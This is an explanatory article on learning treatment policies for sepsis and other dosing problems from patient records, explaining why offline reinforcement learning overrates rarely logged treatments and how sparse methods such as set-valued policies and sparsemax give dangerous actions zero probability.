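# Treatment policies that never choose dangerous actions, and learning them from patient records

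## What is a treatment policy, and why not learn it by trial and error?

A treatment policy is a rule that gives, for each condition a patient may be in, the probability of choosing each available treatment. Doctors follow such rules loosely, through training and guidelines. Researchers also compute them from data, mostly with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions whose results may appear only much later. They have tried it on problems such as fluid dosing, chemotherapy, ventilation and insulin. Some of the resulting policies vary their choice among several treatments and give others a probability of exactly zero. This protects patients only if the excluded treatments are the dangerous ones, which a computer would have to identify without trying them on people.

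### Sepsis care as a decision problem

Sepsis is organ failure that sets in when the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) cites an estimate that it contributes to about one in five deaths worldwide. Doctors usually begin with intravenous fluid, and if blood pressure stays too low they add a vasopressor, a drug that raises it. More than 40% of patients who reach that stage, septic shock, die in hospital, and the right balance between fluid and vasopressor is still in dispute, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Excess fluid can collect in the tissues and damage organs, and *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) notes that sepsis treatment may itself contribute to a patient's decline.

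The usual way to turn this into a problem for a computer comes from Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It has three ingredients:

- The **state** is a summary of the patient at one moment. Komorowski and colleagues took 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and age, and sorted similar records into 750 groups.
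- The **action** is the treatment over the next four hours: one of five levels of fluid combined with one of five levels of vasopressor, so 25 in all.
- The **reward** is the score the computer tries to maximise. Here it is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, with nothing in between.

A patient's record then becomes a chain of states and actions, up to 72 hours long, with a single reward at the end. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) still uses this setup, with a language model proposing treatments from the same kind of 25-action grid.

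None of these ingredients is a fact of nature. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, sorted sepsis records into 100 groups, learned a policy, and repeated the exercise from different random starting points. The repeats agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices. The dose levels move around too. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use clinically chosen boundaries where Komorowski and colleagues had split the logged doses into quarters:

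| Level | Fluid per 4 hours, Komorowski and colleagues (mL) | Fluid per 4 hours, Sun and Tang (mL) | Vasopressor, Sun and Tang (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | none |
| 2 | up to 50 | under 500 | under 0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 500–1,000 | 0.08–0.20 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 1,000–2,000 | 0.20–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | 2,000 or more | 0.45 or more |

A policy that never picks the top fluid level therefore rules out doses over about half a litre in one study, but only doses of two litres or more in the other. The top level has no upper limit, so a policy that allows it does not by itself cap the dose.

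The four-hour step is another simplification. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) examined intensive-care patients on insulin and found that cutting time into fixed blocks often confuses the order of cause and effect. When a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same block, the insulin change appeared to come first in the processed data more than 70% of the time.

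### Policies and their values

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. Its **support** in a state is the set of actions with probability above zero. A policy that gives one treatment probability 0.7, another 0.3 and the remaining 23 zero has two actions in its support, so it is a **sparse policy**. A **full-support policy** gives every action a probability above zero. When the dose is a continuous number, researchers commonly use a Gaussian policy, a bell curve centred on a preferred dose. Li, Zhou and Zhu (2023), in *Quasi-optimal Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions*, object that the curve never reaches zero, so the policy can in principle pick an arbitrarily high dose.

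The computer compares treatments by their **action value**, written Q(s, a), which is the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Choudhary and colleagues use a version of the sepsis problem in which survival earns 1, death earns 0, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Q is then the probability that the patient survives.

Only the end of the chain carries a reward, so the method has to pass value backwards from later states to earlier ones. The Bellman equation does this. In words, the value of a treatment equals the reward it brings at once plus the value of what follows, averaged over the ways things may turn out:

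Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, a′ the action the policy takes there, and E the average. The discount factor γ sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. Komorowski and colleagues set it to 0.99, and Choudhary and colleagues set it to 1. Suppose that after a dose of fluid a patient is equally likely to be stable, with a 90% chance of survival, or to be in a worse state, with a 60% chance. The value of the dose is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.75.

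The value of a state is the average Q of the available actions, weighted by how often the policy picks each one. The **advantage** of an action is its Q minus the state's value. If the patient's state has a value of 0.70 under the current policy, this dose of fluid has an advantage of +0.05, so a learner would raise the probability of choosing it.

### Trial and error on patients

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program has to estimate the values itself. It acts, observes the result, revises its estimates and acts again. It must also **explore**, which means sometimes taking an action that does not look best, because it cannot learn the value of an action it never takes. In a board game, the worst that exploring can do is lose the game.

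Trial and error would be riskier in intensive care. The sepsis records used by Choudhary and colleagues contain about 13 treatment decisions per patient, so a program that chose at random 5% of the time would give about half of all patients at least one random treatment. It would also need many patients. When Choudhary and colleagues ran five standard learning methods on simulated sepsis patients, the methods took between about 105,000 and 387,000 patients to settle. The database behind that simulation holds records from about 17,000 real patients, gathered over a decade.

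Frost and colleagues conclude that exploring potentially harmful treatments would expose patients to risks that nobody could justify outside a formal trial. In a trial, reviewers examine the treatments beforehand, patients or their representatives normally consent, and the organisers can stop if one group does badly. Informed doctors should also be able to consider every treatment on offer a reasonable choice. A program that learns by exploring has none of these safeguards. It may try a dose because almost nobody has given it, even if doctors have avoided that dose because they expect it to kill the patient.

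Doctors disagree about how to treat sepsis, and Komorowski and colleagues call the variation in treatment extreme. But each doctor was choosing what seemed best for the patient, whereas a program that explores sometimes picks an action to learn its effect. The disagreement does provide data, because different doctors gave similar patients different doses and the hospital recorded what happened.

### Learning from records, and where it goes wrong

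**Offline reinforcement learning** learns a policy only from such records, using a fixed set of past states, actions and outcomes and no new trials. The **behaviour policy** is the policy that produced the records, which in medicine is usually the clinicians' own practice. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that learning from records may be the only workable option in health care, where treating people with a half-trained policy is unacceptable.

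The trouble is that the program has to judge treatments that the doctors hardly used. Take one patient state, three treatments and some invented numbers:

| Treatment | Times in the records | Survivors | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: moderate fluid | 500 | 390 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| B: moderate fluid, low vasopressor | 300 | 222 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| C: no fluid, high vasopressor | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

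Treatment C is a **rarely logged action**, meaning the records contain too few uses of it in this state to estimate its effect reliably. Half of the patients who get it die, but all three in the records lived, which had a one-in-eight chance of happening. A learner that picks the treatment with the highest estimated survival chooses C, and survival falls from 78% to 50%.

The same error can occur in many states. The estimate for C is right on average, since in other states like this one the three patients will include one or more deaths. But the learner chooses C only in the states where all three happened to survive, so picking the action with the highest estimate favours overestimates. If all 750 states looked like this one, C would have a perfect record in about 94 of them, and the policy would recommend it in each of those.

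The Bellman equation then carries this error back to earlier treatments. Suppose an earlier treatment leads half the time to this state and half the time to a state worth 0.60. If A is the follow-up in this state, the earlier treatment is really worth 0.69. The learner values this state at 1.00 instead of 0.78, so it estimates the earlier treatment's value as 0.80. It therefore prefers that treatment to one that is really worth 0.75, even if the records contain thousands of examples of both.

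A program learning online would correct this error by giving C to the next few patients. Some would die, and the estimate would drop below 0.78. Testing C on patients this way would be unethical, so the program has to learn offline, where the estimate stays at 1.00.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and showed how severe it can be. They trained two copies of a learning program at the same time on a simulated one-legged robot. One copy controlled the robot. The other learned from the same data but never acted, and it did much worse in every run. In another test, the records came from a well-trained expert, and the learner soon drifted away from the expert's actions towards others whose values it had overestimated. Adding more records doesn't reliably fix the problem, because records from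 the same behaviour policy can leave much the same gaps. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment on another simulated robot in which performance rose and then collapsed as training continued, and adding records generally didn't prevent the collapse.

Hospital records contain few or no examples of many combinations of patient state and action. With some 700 states and 25 actions, about 17,000 patients with 13 decisions each would provide only about a dozen examples per combination, even if the doctors had spread their choices evenly. They did not. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023) reports that in one sepsis dataset the most common action made up 27.1% of the decisions and the rarest 1.9%.

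Choudhary and colleagues measured the effect of this on the sepsis problem. Komorowski and colleagues had already left out transitions that appeared fewer than five times, to guard against rare events. In the simulated hospital, 96% of patients survived under the best policy with a cut-off of five occurrences for each action in a state, and 88% survived with a cut-off of 20. In the actual records, 77% survived.

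A policy that cuts deaths from 23% to 4% just by changing how fluids and vasopressors are given is hard to believe, and Choudhary and colleagues suspect that it relied on rare actions that had turned out well by chance. When they removed permitted actions at random, results varied more under the looser cut-off, which fits that explanation. Some of the discarded treatments may have been good, though, so the eight-point gap may not all be error. The 88% also comes from a simulation, and they warn against drawing medical conclusions from it.

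Sometimes any clinician could see the error. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records had almost no data on what happens to these patients without it, so minimal treatment scored higher than treatments with known bad outcomes.

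The obvious remedy is to forbid actions that rarely appear in the records. This deals with unreliable estimates, which are a separate problem from dangerous actions. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) points out that an action doctors rarely took is not necessarily unsafe. It may be new, expensive or out of fashion. A common treatment can also be wrong for a particular patient.

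The same problems arise outside medicine. Li and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose steering angle has a physical limit, so a bell curve over angles gives some probability to turns the car can't make. Industrial control also has the problem of missing data. A chemical plant's logs cover few hours near the pressure at which a vessel might burst, because operators keep well below it, and nobody will raise the pressure that far just to collect data.

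## Why should a dangerous treatment have no chance at all, and why not always give the same one?

Even when we know which treatments are dangerous for a patient, a policy could still give them a very small probability instead of none, and most standard policies do. Whether this matters depends largely on how many times the policy chooses a treatment.

### Small risks add up

A sepsis record that covers 72 hours in four-hour steps contains 18 decisions. If a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking a dangerous treatment at each decision, about 1.8% of patients (1 − 0.999¹⁸) will get at least one.

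| Chance at each decision | Patients per 100,000 who get the treatment at least once in 18 decisions |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 16,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 180 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 2 |

These figures apply when the treatment is dangerous at all 18 steps. If it is dangerous at only two of them, the 1-in-1,000 policy harms about 0.2% of patients.

The risk is higher with continuous doses. If a drug's safe range is 3 to 6 units and a policy draws each dose from a Gaussian with mean 4.5 and standard deviation 0.67, the limits lie 2.24 standard deviations from the mean, and about 2.5% of doses fall outside them. Over 24 independent decisions, about 46% of patients get at least one dose outside the safe range.

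Most of those doses exceed the limit only slightly. A dose above 7 units occurs about once in 10,000 decisions, or in about 0.2% of patients over 24 decisions, so the 46% is alarming only if harm starts just above the limit. Narrowing the curve to a standard deviation of 0.4 would reduce the 46% to about 0.4%, but it would also remove much of the variation among safe doses and still leave a small chance of exceeding the limit.

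### Why not just cut the curve off?

The usual fix is to clip the dose, which means drawing from the ordinary Gaussian and changing any draw above 6 units to exactly 6. Doses above 6 then have zero probability, but all the probability from the tail moves to the limit. In the example, 1.3% of doses are now exactly 6 units, and about 26% of patients get this maximum dose at least once. If the Gaussian is centered at 5.5 units, 23% of all doses are the maximum.

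Training can greatly increase the share of actions at or near the limits. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a program to control a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles. The program drew muscle commands from a clipped Gaussian, and 89% of them ended up within 5% of a limit. Turning off the randomness only lowered this to 84%. In 82% of cases, the centre of the Gaussian had moved outside the permitted range.

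Once the centre is well outside the limits, moving it a little barely changes the program's action, so the reward gives little signal to bring it back. *SOMA* (2026) describes the same effect in a four-legged robot, where clipping weakens the learning signal near the limits and training stalls. Extreme commands may be fine for walking, and He and colleagues point out that policies of this kind can score well. In dosing, the same pattern would mean swinging between the smallest and largest permitted doses.

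Squashing is a smoother alternative. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), a standard learning algorithm, passes each Gaussian draw through the tanh function, which turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Every value in that interval remains possible. Suppose a pump can deliver 0 to 10 units and the safe range for this patient is still 3 to 6. Squashing the curve onto the pump's range rules out only doses that the pump can't deliver. If the squashed curve is centred on 4.5 and about as wide as before, about 2% of doses still fall outside the safe range.

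*Rethinking Soft Actor-Critic in High-Dimensional Action Spaces* (2024) shows that squashing also distorts the curve, raising the probability density near the limits and lowering it in the middle. When He and colleagues replaced clipping with squashing and kept the usual bonus for randomness, 71% of muscle commands still fell near a limit. The share dropped to 19% when they calculated the bonus from the squashed commands instead of the original draws.

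A programmer could clip or squash the curve onto the safe range, or use a Beta distribution, which only produces values within a fixed interval. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) uses a Beta distribution for steering and braking in a racing simulation, so that every draw is a valid command. These methods all need someone to supply the right range for each patient, and they work only if the safe doses form one unbroken interval. The q-Gaussian with an index below 1, a bell curve that reaches zero at a finite distance from its centre, removes the first requirement because its limits can be learned.

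### Limits on average harm

Much research on safe reinforcement learning doesn't forbid actions at all. It gives each undesirable event a cost and limits the total. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, distinguish two kinds of limit. A **hard constraint** allows no violation at any step, while a **soft constraint** keeps the expected total cost below a threshold:

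- Hard: c(sₜ, aₜ) = 0 at every step t
- Soft: E[ Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ l

Here c is the cost of taking action a in state s, and l is the limit. If each dangerous treatment costs 1, the 1-in-1,000 policy has an expected cost of 0.018 per patient. It satisfies a soft limit of 0.02 even though nearly 2% of patients get the dangerous treatment. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) rejects soft limits for safety-critical work for this reason.

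A learner that maximises reward will tend to use all of its allowance for dangerous treatments. Suppose a safe treatment gives 78% survival, and a dangerous one gives 80% but leaves some survivors with a permanent injury that isn't counted in the reward. If the policy may use the dangerous treatment for at most 5% of patients on average, the highest-scoring policy gives it to exactly 5% of them, chosen at random, and survival rises to 78.1%.

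Zhu, Dong and Lam (2019), in *Efficient Inference and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that without a cost limit, the best policy always makes the same choice in a given state, provided that one action there is best. When a cost limit restricts the policy, the best one may randomise between two actions in one state. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) adds that mixing a forbidden action with a safe one can improve the score under an average limit, but not under a limit that applies at every step. A learner under an average limit can therefore score better by giving a dangerous treatment some chance of being chosen.

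An average can also hide harm that is concentrated in a few runs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but one run in ten has a cost of four times the limit.

They then tested five standard algorithms on simulated robots that had to navigate around hazards. In the worst tenth of runs, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of the trained policies also exceeded the limit on average cost across all runs, so these results mainly show that the algorithms failed at the task they were trained for. The clearest example of an acceptable average hiding very bad runs is an algorithm called CPO, which had an average cost of 19 overall but 139 in its worst tenth of runs. Stricter limits didn't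 solve the problem in navigation, where the robots almost stopped making progress and their worst runs still had costs that were too high. Stricter control did work on two simulated running tasks.

Costs can't be negative, so a soft limit of zero on their total amounts to a hard constraint. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) states its problem this way and tries to learn from data with no unsafe examples, or at most 100. Zheng and colleagues find a total of exactly zero hard to work with, because small estimation errors push the estimated cost above it, so they track the single worst violation along a path instead of the sum. In states from which no policy can avoid a violation, their method tries only to keep the violation small. The medical equivalent of such a state is a dead-end, from which a bad outcome follows whatever the treatment.

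A policy can guarantee that it will never choose a certain drug, but not that a patient's blood pressure will never collapse. Giving a treatment zero probability is therefore a weaker guarantee than ruling out an outcome, but a programmer can check it by listing the permitted actions. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that also works at the level of single actions. It checks each proposed action against a cost threshold just before use, although the threshold changes with the remaining budget.

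### Is zero really different from very small?

One might object that a policy should be judged by its expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by how bad it is. Medicine routinely accepts small risks, such as the chance of death in any operation. If a policy chose a dangerous drug once in a billion decisions, it would do so on average about 0.02 times across a million patients with 18 decisions each, far less often than ordinary prescribing errors occur.

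The objection is correct when the probability is that small, because replacing it with an exact zero would make no measurable difference. But the Gaussian in the dosing example produces a dose outside the safe range once in 40 decisions. A designer who relied on a tiny probability instead of zero would have to show that it stays tiny in every state a patient might reach, which is hard to do for a neural network.

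The comparison with surgery also fails because a surgeon accepts a risk in return for a possible benefit, while choosing a treatment with lower survival offers none here. Treatment A from the earlier example has 78% survival, and treatment C has 50%. If the policy picks C with probability p and A otherwise, survival is 0.78 − 0.28p. Survival falls as p rises, so even someone who cares only about expected harm should set p to zero. A full-support policy gives C some probability only because its curve never reaches zero, and a doctor could not give the patient's family a clinical reason for choosing C.

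Some harms are irreversible, and correcting the policy afterwards cannot help a patient who has died. A very large penalty could represent this, but the acceptable probability of giving a dangerous treatment would then depend on the size of the penalty someone chose. Estimates of harm are also least reliable for treatments that rarely appear in the records. If treatment C is ten times as harmful as estimated, a policy designed around an acceptable level of expected harm will give it ten times too often. Excluding C requires knowing only that it is worse than A.

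That knowledge can also be wrong. If C is actually the better treatment, a policy that never uses it will never produce the data to correct the mistake. I therefore think the case for zero probability is strong where the danger is well established, and much weaker where someone only suspects it.

### Dangerous for one patient, useful for another

Few treatments are dangerous for everybody. Doctors call a contraindication absolute when a patient's condition rules a treatment out, and relative when the condition raises the risk but the benefit may still outweigh it. For clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack, a previous brain bleed is normally an absolute contraindication, while major surgery in the past few weeks is usually a relative one.

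Only absolute contraindications translate directly into a probability of zero. With a relative contraindication, the risk has to be weighed against the benefit, so the treatment should stay available, with its risk counted in its value or left to the doctor's judgement. Which treatments get zero probability also has to depend on the patient's state. Insulin can save a patient with very high blood sugar and kill one whose blood sugar is already low, so no single cap on the dose would suit both.

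A cap on the maximum dose also doesn't prevent undertreatment. For a patient in deep shock, the dangerous action may be to give no vasopressor at all. Gottesman and colleagues learned policies that made this kind of mistake, recommending minimal treatment for the sickest patients.

### Why not always give the best treatment?

A deterministic policy always gives the same treatment in the same state, so every other treatment has a probability of zero. If one treatment clearly has the highest value, mixing in others can only lower the expected reward, so any argument for varying the treatment must rest on something other than expected reward.

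Often no treatment is clearly best. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) shows that different learning methods can recommend different treatments for the same patient from the same data, because several treatments do about equally well. A single recommendation then looks more certain than it is. The reward also usually leaves things out. If it counts only survival, two doses may score the same although one has worse side effects. A doctor may know about an allergy that isn't in the program's data, and a patient may prefer the less invasive option.

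These are reasons to offer a choice, but they don't require the computer to pick at random. One reason to pick at random is to learn how the treatments compare. If a hospital always gave treatment A in some state, its new records would contain no data on B in that state. Suppose instead that it gives A to 70% of patients and B to 30%, and that their true survival rates are 78% and 74%. After 1,000 patients, the standard error of the difference is about three percentage points, too large to separate the two reliably. After 10,000, it is about 0.9 points, which is small enough to do so.

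Random choice also makes the comparison fairer. Doctors choose treatments partly for reasons that never reach the records, such as how ill a patient looks. When a program picks the treatment at random with a known probability, those reasons can't affect which treatment a patient gets. The drawback is that some patients get B, which turns out to be slightly worse. As in a trial, that is acceptable only while doctors are unsure which treatment is better.

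### Recommending a set of treatments

In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) developed a **set-valued policy**, which gives the doctor a set of nearly equivalent treatments in each state. It assigns no probabilities to them, but it becomes a sparse policy if a program picks from the set at random.

The value of each treatment assumes the best possible choices afterwards, so if the set includes every treatment whose value is within, say, 5% of the best, the total loss can be much larger than 5%. If the doctor's choice loses 5% at each of 18 decisions, only 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%, of the original value is left.

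Tang and colleagues therefore assume the worst about later choices. The value of a state is the value of the worst treatment in its set, and a treatment enters the set only if it passes this test:

Qᵖ(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) V*(s)

Here V*(s) is the best value achievable from the state, ζ is the permitted loss as a fraction of that value, and Qᵖ(s, a) is the value of the treatment if every later choice is the worst one in its set. This is called the near-greedy rule. The permitted loss is relative because a fixed one would be too large for very sick patients. A loss of 4.5 percentage points is a twentieth of a 90% chance of survival, but nearly a quarter of a 20% chance.

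The rule has exactly one solution, and that solution stays within the permitted loss, if rewards are never negative and a patient can never return to an earlier state. The proof works backwards from the end. If every later state keeps at least 1 − ζ of its best value, the best treatment in the current state passes the test, so the set of allowed treatments is never empty. The worst treatment in the set also passed the test, so the current state stays within the permitted loss too.

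In a simulated game where a character must cross a frozen lake without falling through the ice, the method found several nearly equivalent routes and stayed within the permitted loss. With margins below 4%, the simpler rule exceeded that loss while offering only slightly more choice. In problems where states could recur, the near-greedy method sometimes failed to converge, especially with large margins or when distant rewards counted heavily.

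Tang and colleagues then applied the method to the records of 20,940 sepsis patients. With a 5% margin, half of the states had more than one recommended treatment. On the usual scale from −100 to +100, the set-valued policy scored 84.3 and the single-best policy 91.6 by one estimation method, and 89.7 and 92.2 by another. The clinicians' actual score was 73.1. The proof doesn't cover this problem, since deaths earn negative rewards and patients can return to earlier states. Li and colleagues also object that the method isn't suited to fully offline learning, although Tang and colleagues did run it on patient records for sepsis.

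The scores are also for a policy without exact zeros, because the evaluation gave 1% of the probability to treatments outside the recommended set so that it could use more records. If a hospital used that version for 18 decisions per patient, about one patient in six would get at least one treatment the policy didn't recommend.

One result shows that near-equivalent treatments are not necessarily safe. In some states, the method rated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor as nearly equivalent to doing nothing, though a doctor would hardly regard the two options as interchangeable. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that the outcome was similar either way. The rating could also reflect poor data, since doctors rarely leave such patients untreated.

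Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues build their treatment sets from statistical uncertainty. One of their methods calculates a range of plausible outcomes for each treatment, then keeps every treatment whose upper bound reaches the highest lower bound of any treatment. In a simulation where two of four treatments were equally good for some patients, the method returned exactly those two for 81% of those patients with one statistical model, but only 31% with another.

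The method guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the set contains at least one of the best treatments. It doesn't guarantee that the others are any good. Applying the rule to the three treatments from the earlier example, with ordinary 95% intervals, gives this:

| Treatment | Survivors in the records | Plausible survival | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 390 of 500 | 74–82% | yes |
| B | 222 of 300 | 69–79% | yes |
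| C | 3 of 3 | 29–100% | yes |

Treatment C stays in the set because the records contain so little data on it. The rule suits a doctor who wants to know which treatments the data can't rule out, but a program that chose at random from this set would give C to a third of patients. Tang and colleagues avoid this particular case by removing treatments that appear fewer than five times in a state.

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues also tried their methods on two medical datasets. The first covered 18,538 cycles of in-vitro fertilisation, with six dose levels of a hormone that stimulates the ovaries. For most patients, the method recommended several doses. As the researchers made it more selective, it dropped high doses first and kept the middle ones. The method maximised the number of follicles, the sacs in which eggs grow, and did not account for the risk of ovarian hyperstimulation, a dangerous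 overreaction to the hormone. A doctor could reduce that risk by choosing the lowest recommended dose.

The other dataset held 32,480 accident records, and the decision was whether to give a massive blood transfusion. The selected method allowed either choice for 15% of new patients. All the methods compared had estimated results close to the clinicians', so the sets of allowed treatments offered flexibility but no clear gain in survival.

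### Dose-escalation trials

Medicine already has a procedure that varies doses within strict limits. When researchers first test a new cancer drug in people, they often use a design called 3+3. They choose a series of increasing doses in advance and give the lowest to three patients. If none has a severe side effect, the next three patients get the next higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the researchers raise the dose only if none of those three has a severe side effect. If two or more patients have severe side effects at a dose, the researchers stop raising it.

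At any point in the trial, every dose above the current step has zero probability of being given. This limit is imperfect, because the trial still has about a 17% chance of moving past a dose that severely harms half of the people who take it. But the researchers raise the dose one step at a time and can stop as soon as patients react badly. A program that learns only from records has to set its limits from the doses that doctors have already given.

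## How can a policy be random and still rule actions out?

After a program estimates a value for each treatment, it needs a rule for turning those values into probabilities. Always choosing the treatment with the highest value rules out all the others but leaves no variety. Softmax, the standard random rule, gives every treatment some chance of being chosen. A small change to the mathematics behind softmax produces a policy that chooses randomly among the better treatments and never picks the rest.

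### A bonus for variety

Softmax comes from maximising the sum of a policy's expected value and a bonus for spreading probability across actions. The formula for the bonus determines whether the resulting policy can give any action a probability of exactly zero.

Lee, Choi and Oh (2017), in *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization*, used a simple bonus. In each state, their program maximises

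Σ π(a) Q(a) + (α/2) (1 − Σ π(a)²)

The sum Σ π(a)² is the chance that two independent draws from the policy pick the same treatment, so the bracket is the chance that they differ. It equals 0 for a policy that always picks the same treatment, 0.5 for an even split between two treatments, and 0.96 for an even split among 25. α sets how much value the program gives up for variety.

Adding a little probability to treatment a raises the expected value by Q(a) per unit of probability and lowers the bonus by απ(a) per unit, so the gain per unit is Q(a) − απ(a). Under the best policy, this gain is the same for every treatment in the support, since otherwise the program could improve the total by moving probability from one treatment to another. If λ is the shared gain, then π(a) = (Q(a) − λ)/α.

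A treatment with a value below λ cannot reach that level even at zero probability, where its gain is simply Q(a). Any probability given to it would earn more elsewhere, so it gets none. With τ = λ/α, the whole solution is

π(a) = max( Q(a)/α − τ, 0 )

where τ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This rule is called **sparsemax**. Martins and Astudillo introduced it in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016), where they define it geometrically: it takes a list of scores and returns the closest list that is a valid set of probabilities.

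### A worked example

Take α = 1 and three treatments with values of 1.0, 0.8 and −0.5. To find τ, assume that all three are in the support. The values sum to 1.3, so τ = (1.3 − 1)/3 = 0.1, and the probabilities would be 0.9, 0.7 and −0.6. A probability can't be negative, so the third treatment leaves the support and gets a probability of 0. The other two values sum to 1.8, which gives τ = (1.8 − 1)/2 = 0.4 and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

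| Value | Sparsemax | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.11 |

Softmax uses a different bonus, α times the Shannon entropy −Σ π(a) ln π(a). The resulting policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/α). An exponential is always positive, so every action has a nonzero probability.

Moving one percentage point of probability from the best treatment to the worst, starting from the sparsemax policy, lowers the expected value by 0.015. Lee and colleagues' bonus rises by only 0.006, so the sum of expected value and bonus falls. With Shannon entropy as the bonus, the sum rises, because the entropy increases by 0.051.

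Kim (2026), in *Entropy-Generated Attention Beyond Softmax and Entmax*, gives the general reason. The slope of Shannon entropy becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, so giving a treatment a tiny probability always raises the entropy bonus by more than it lowers the expected value, however bad the treatment. The slope of Lee and colleagues' bonus stays finite, so a treatment with a bad enough value gets probability zero. The maximisation itself produces these zeros, so nobody has to pick a cut-off and delete small probabilities afterwards.

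### How α controls the choice

Now apply sparsemax to the three sepsis treatments from earlier, with their true survival rates of 78% for A, 74% for B and 50% for C:

| α | A | B | C | C under softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.0007 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

At α = 0.1, sparsemax chooses A 70% of the time, B 30% of the time, and never C. Softmax with the same α has a 3.5% chance of choosing C at each decision. If a patient stayed in this state for 18 decisions, the chance of getting C at least once would be about 47%.

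Sparsemax doesn't guarantee that a bad treatment gets zero probability. C enters the support once α exceeds 0.52, and at α = 1 one patient in six gets it. If α is too small, the policy stops being random. According to *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026), sparsemax puts all the probability on one option exactly when the two highest scores differ by at least 1. The scores here are Q/α, so B gets zero probability when α is 0.04 or less. A hospital that wants to keep comparing A and B without giving anyone C needs an α between 0.04 and 0.52, and these limits differ from state to state.

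Lee and colleagues also bounded how much reward can be lost by adding the bonus. With n actions, the loss is at most α/(1 − γ) times (n − 1)/(2n) for sparsemax, and α/(1 − γ) times ln n for softmax. With 25 actions, the factors that depend on n are 0.48 for sparsemax and 3.2 for softmax. The sparsemax factor stays below one half, while the softmax factor keeps growing as a designer divides the dose range more finely. This comparison assumes the same α for both. With 25 actions, a softmax policy with an α about a seventh as large would have about the same bound, but it would still give every action a nonzero probability.

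In a simulated vehicle with 25 possible actions, Lee and colleagues raised α from 0.1 to 100, and the share of actions to which the sparse policy gave nonzero probability rose from 24% to 99%. For softmax, the share rose from 79% to 100%. Softmax should always give every action a nonzero probability, so the 79% presumably reflects the computer rounding tiny probabilities to zero.

Lee and colleagues' program includes the bonuses from later decisions in Q, so Q is no longer just the probability of survival. With 25 treatments and α = 0.1, each decision can add at most 0.048, and 18 decisions can add at most 0.86, compared with 1 for survival. A treatment could then score well because it leads to states with many similarly valued options, whether or not patients do well there. A designer can avoid this by learning Q without the bonus and applying sparsemax only at the end.

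### Tsallis entropy

Lee and colleagues' bonus and Shannon entropy both belong to a family that the physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed in 1988:

S = (1 − Σ π(a)ᵈ) / (d − 1)

Setting d = 2 gives 1 − Σ π(a)², and letting d approach 1 gives Shannon entropy. For every d above 1, the entropy has a finite slope at zero, so the policy can give some actions a probability of exactly zero. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (Da Costa and Modenesi, 2026) illustrates the range with seven options scored 2.5, 1.8, 1.0, 0.5, 0.2, −0.3 and −1.0. Softmax (d → 1) keeps all seven and gives the worst a probability of about 1.5%. The rule with d = 1.5 keeps the top three, and sparsemax (d = 2) keeps the top two.

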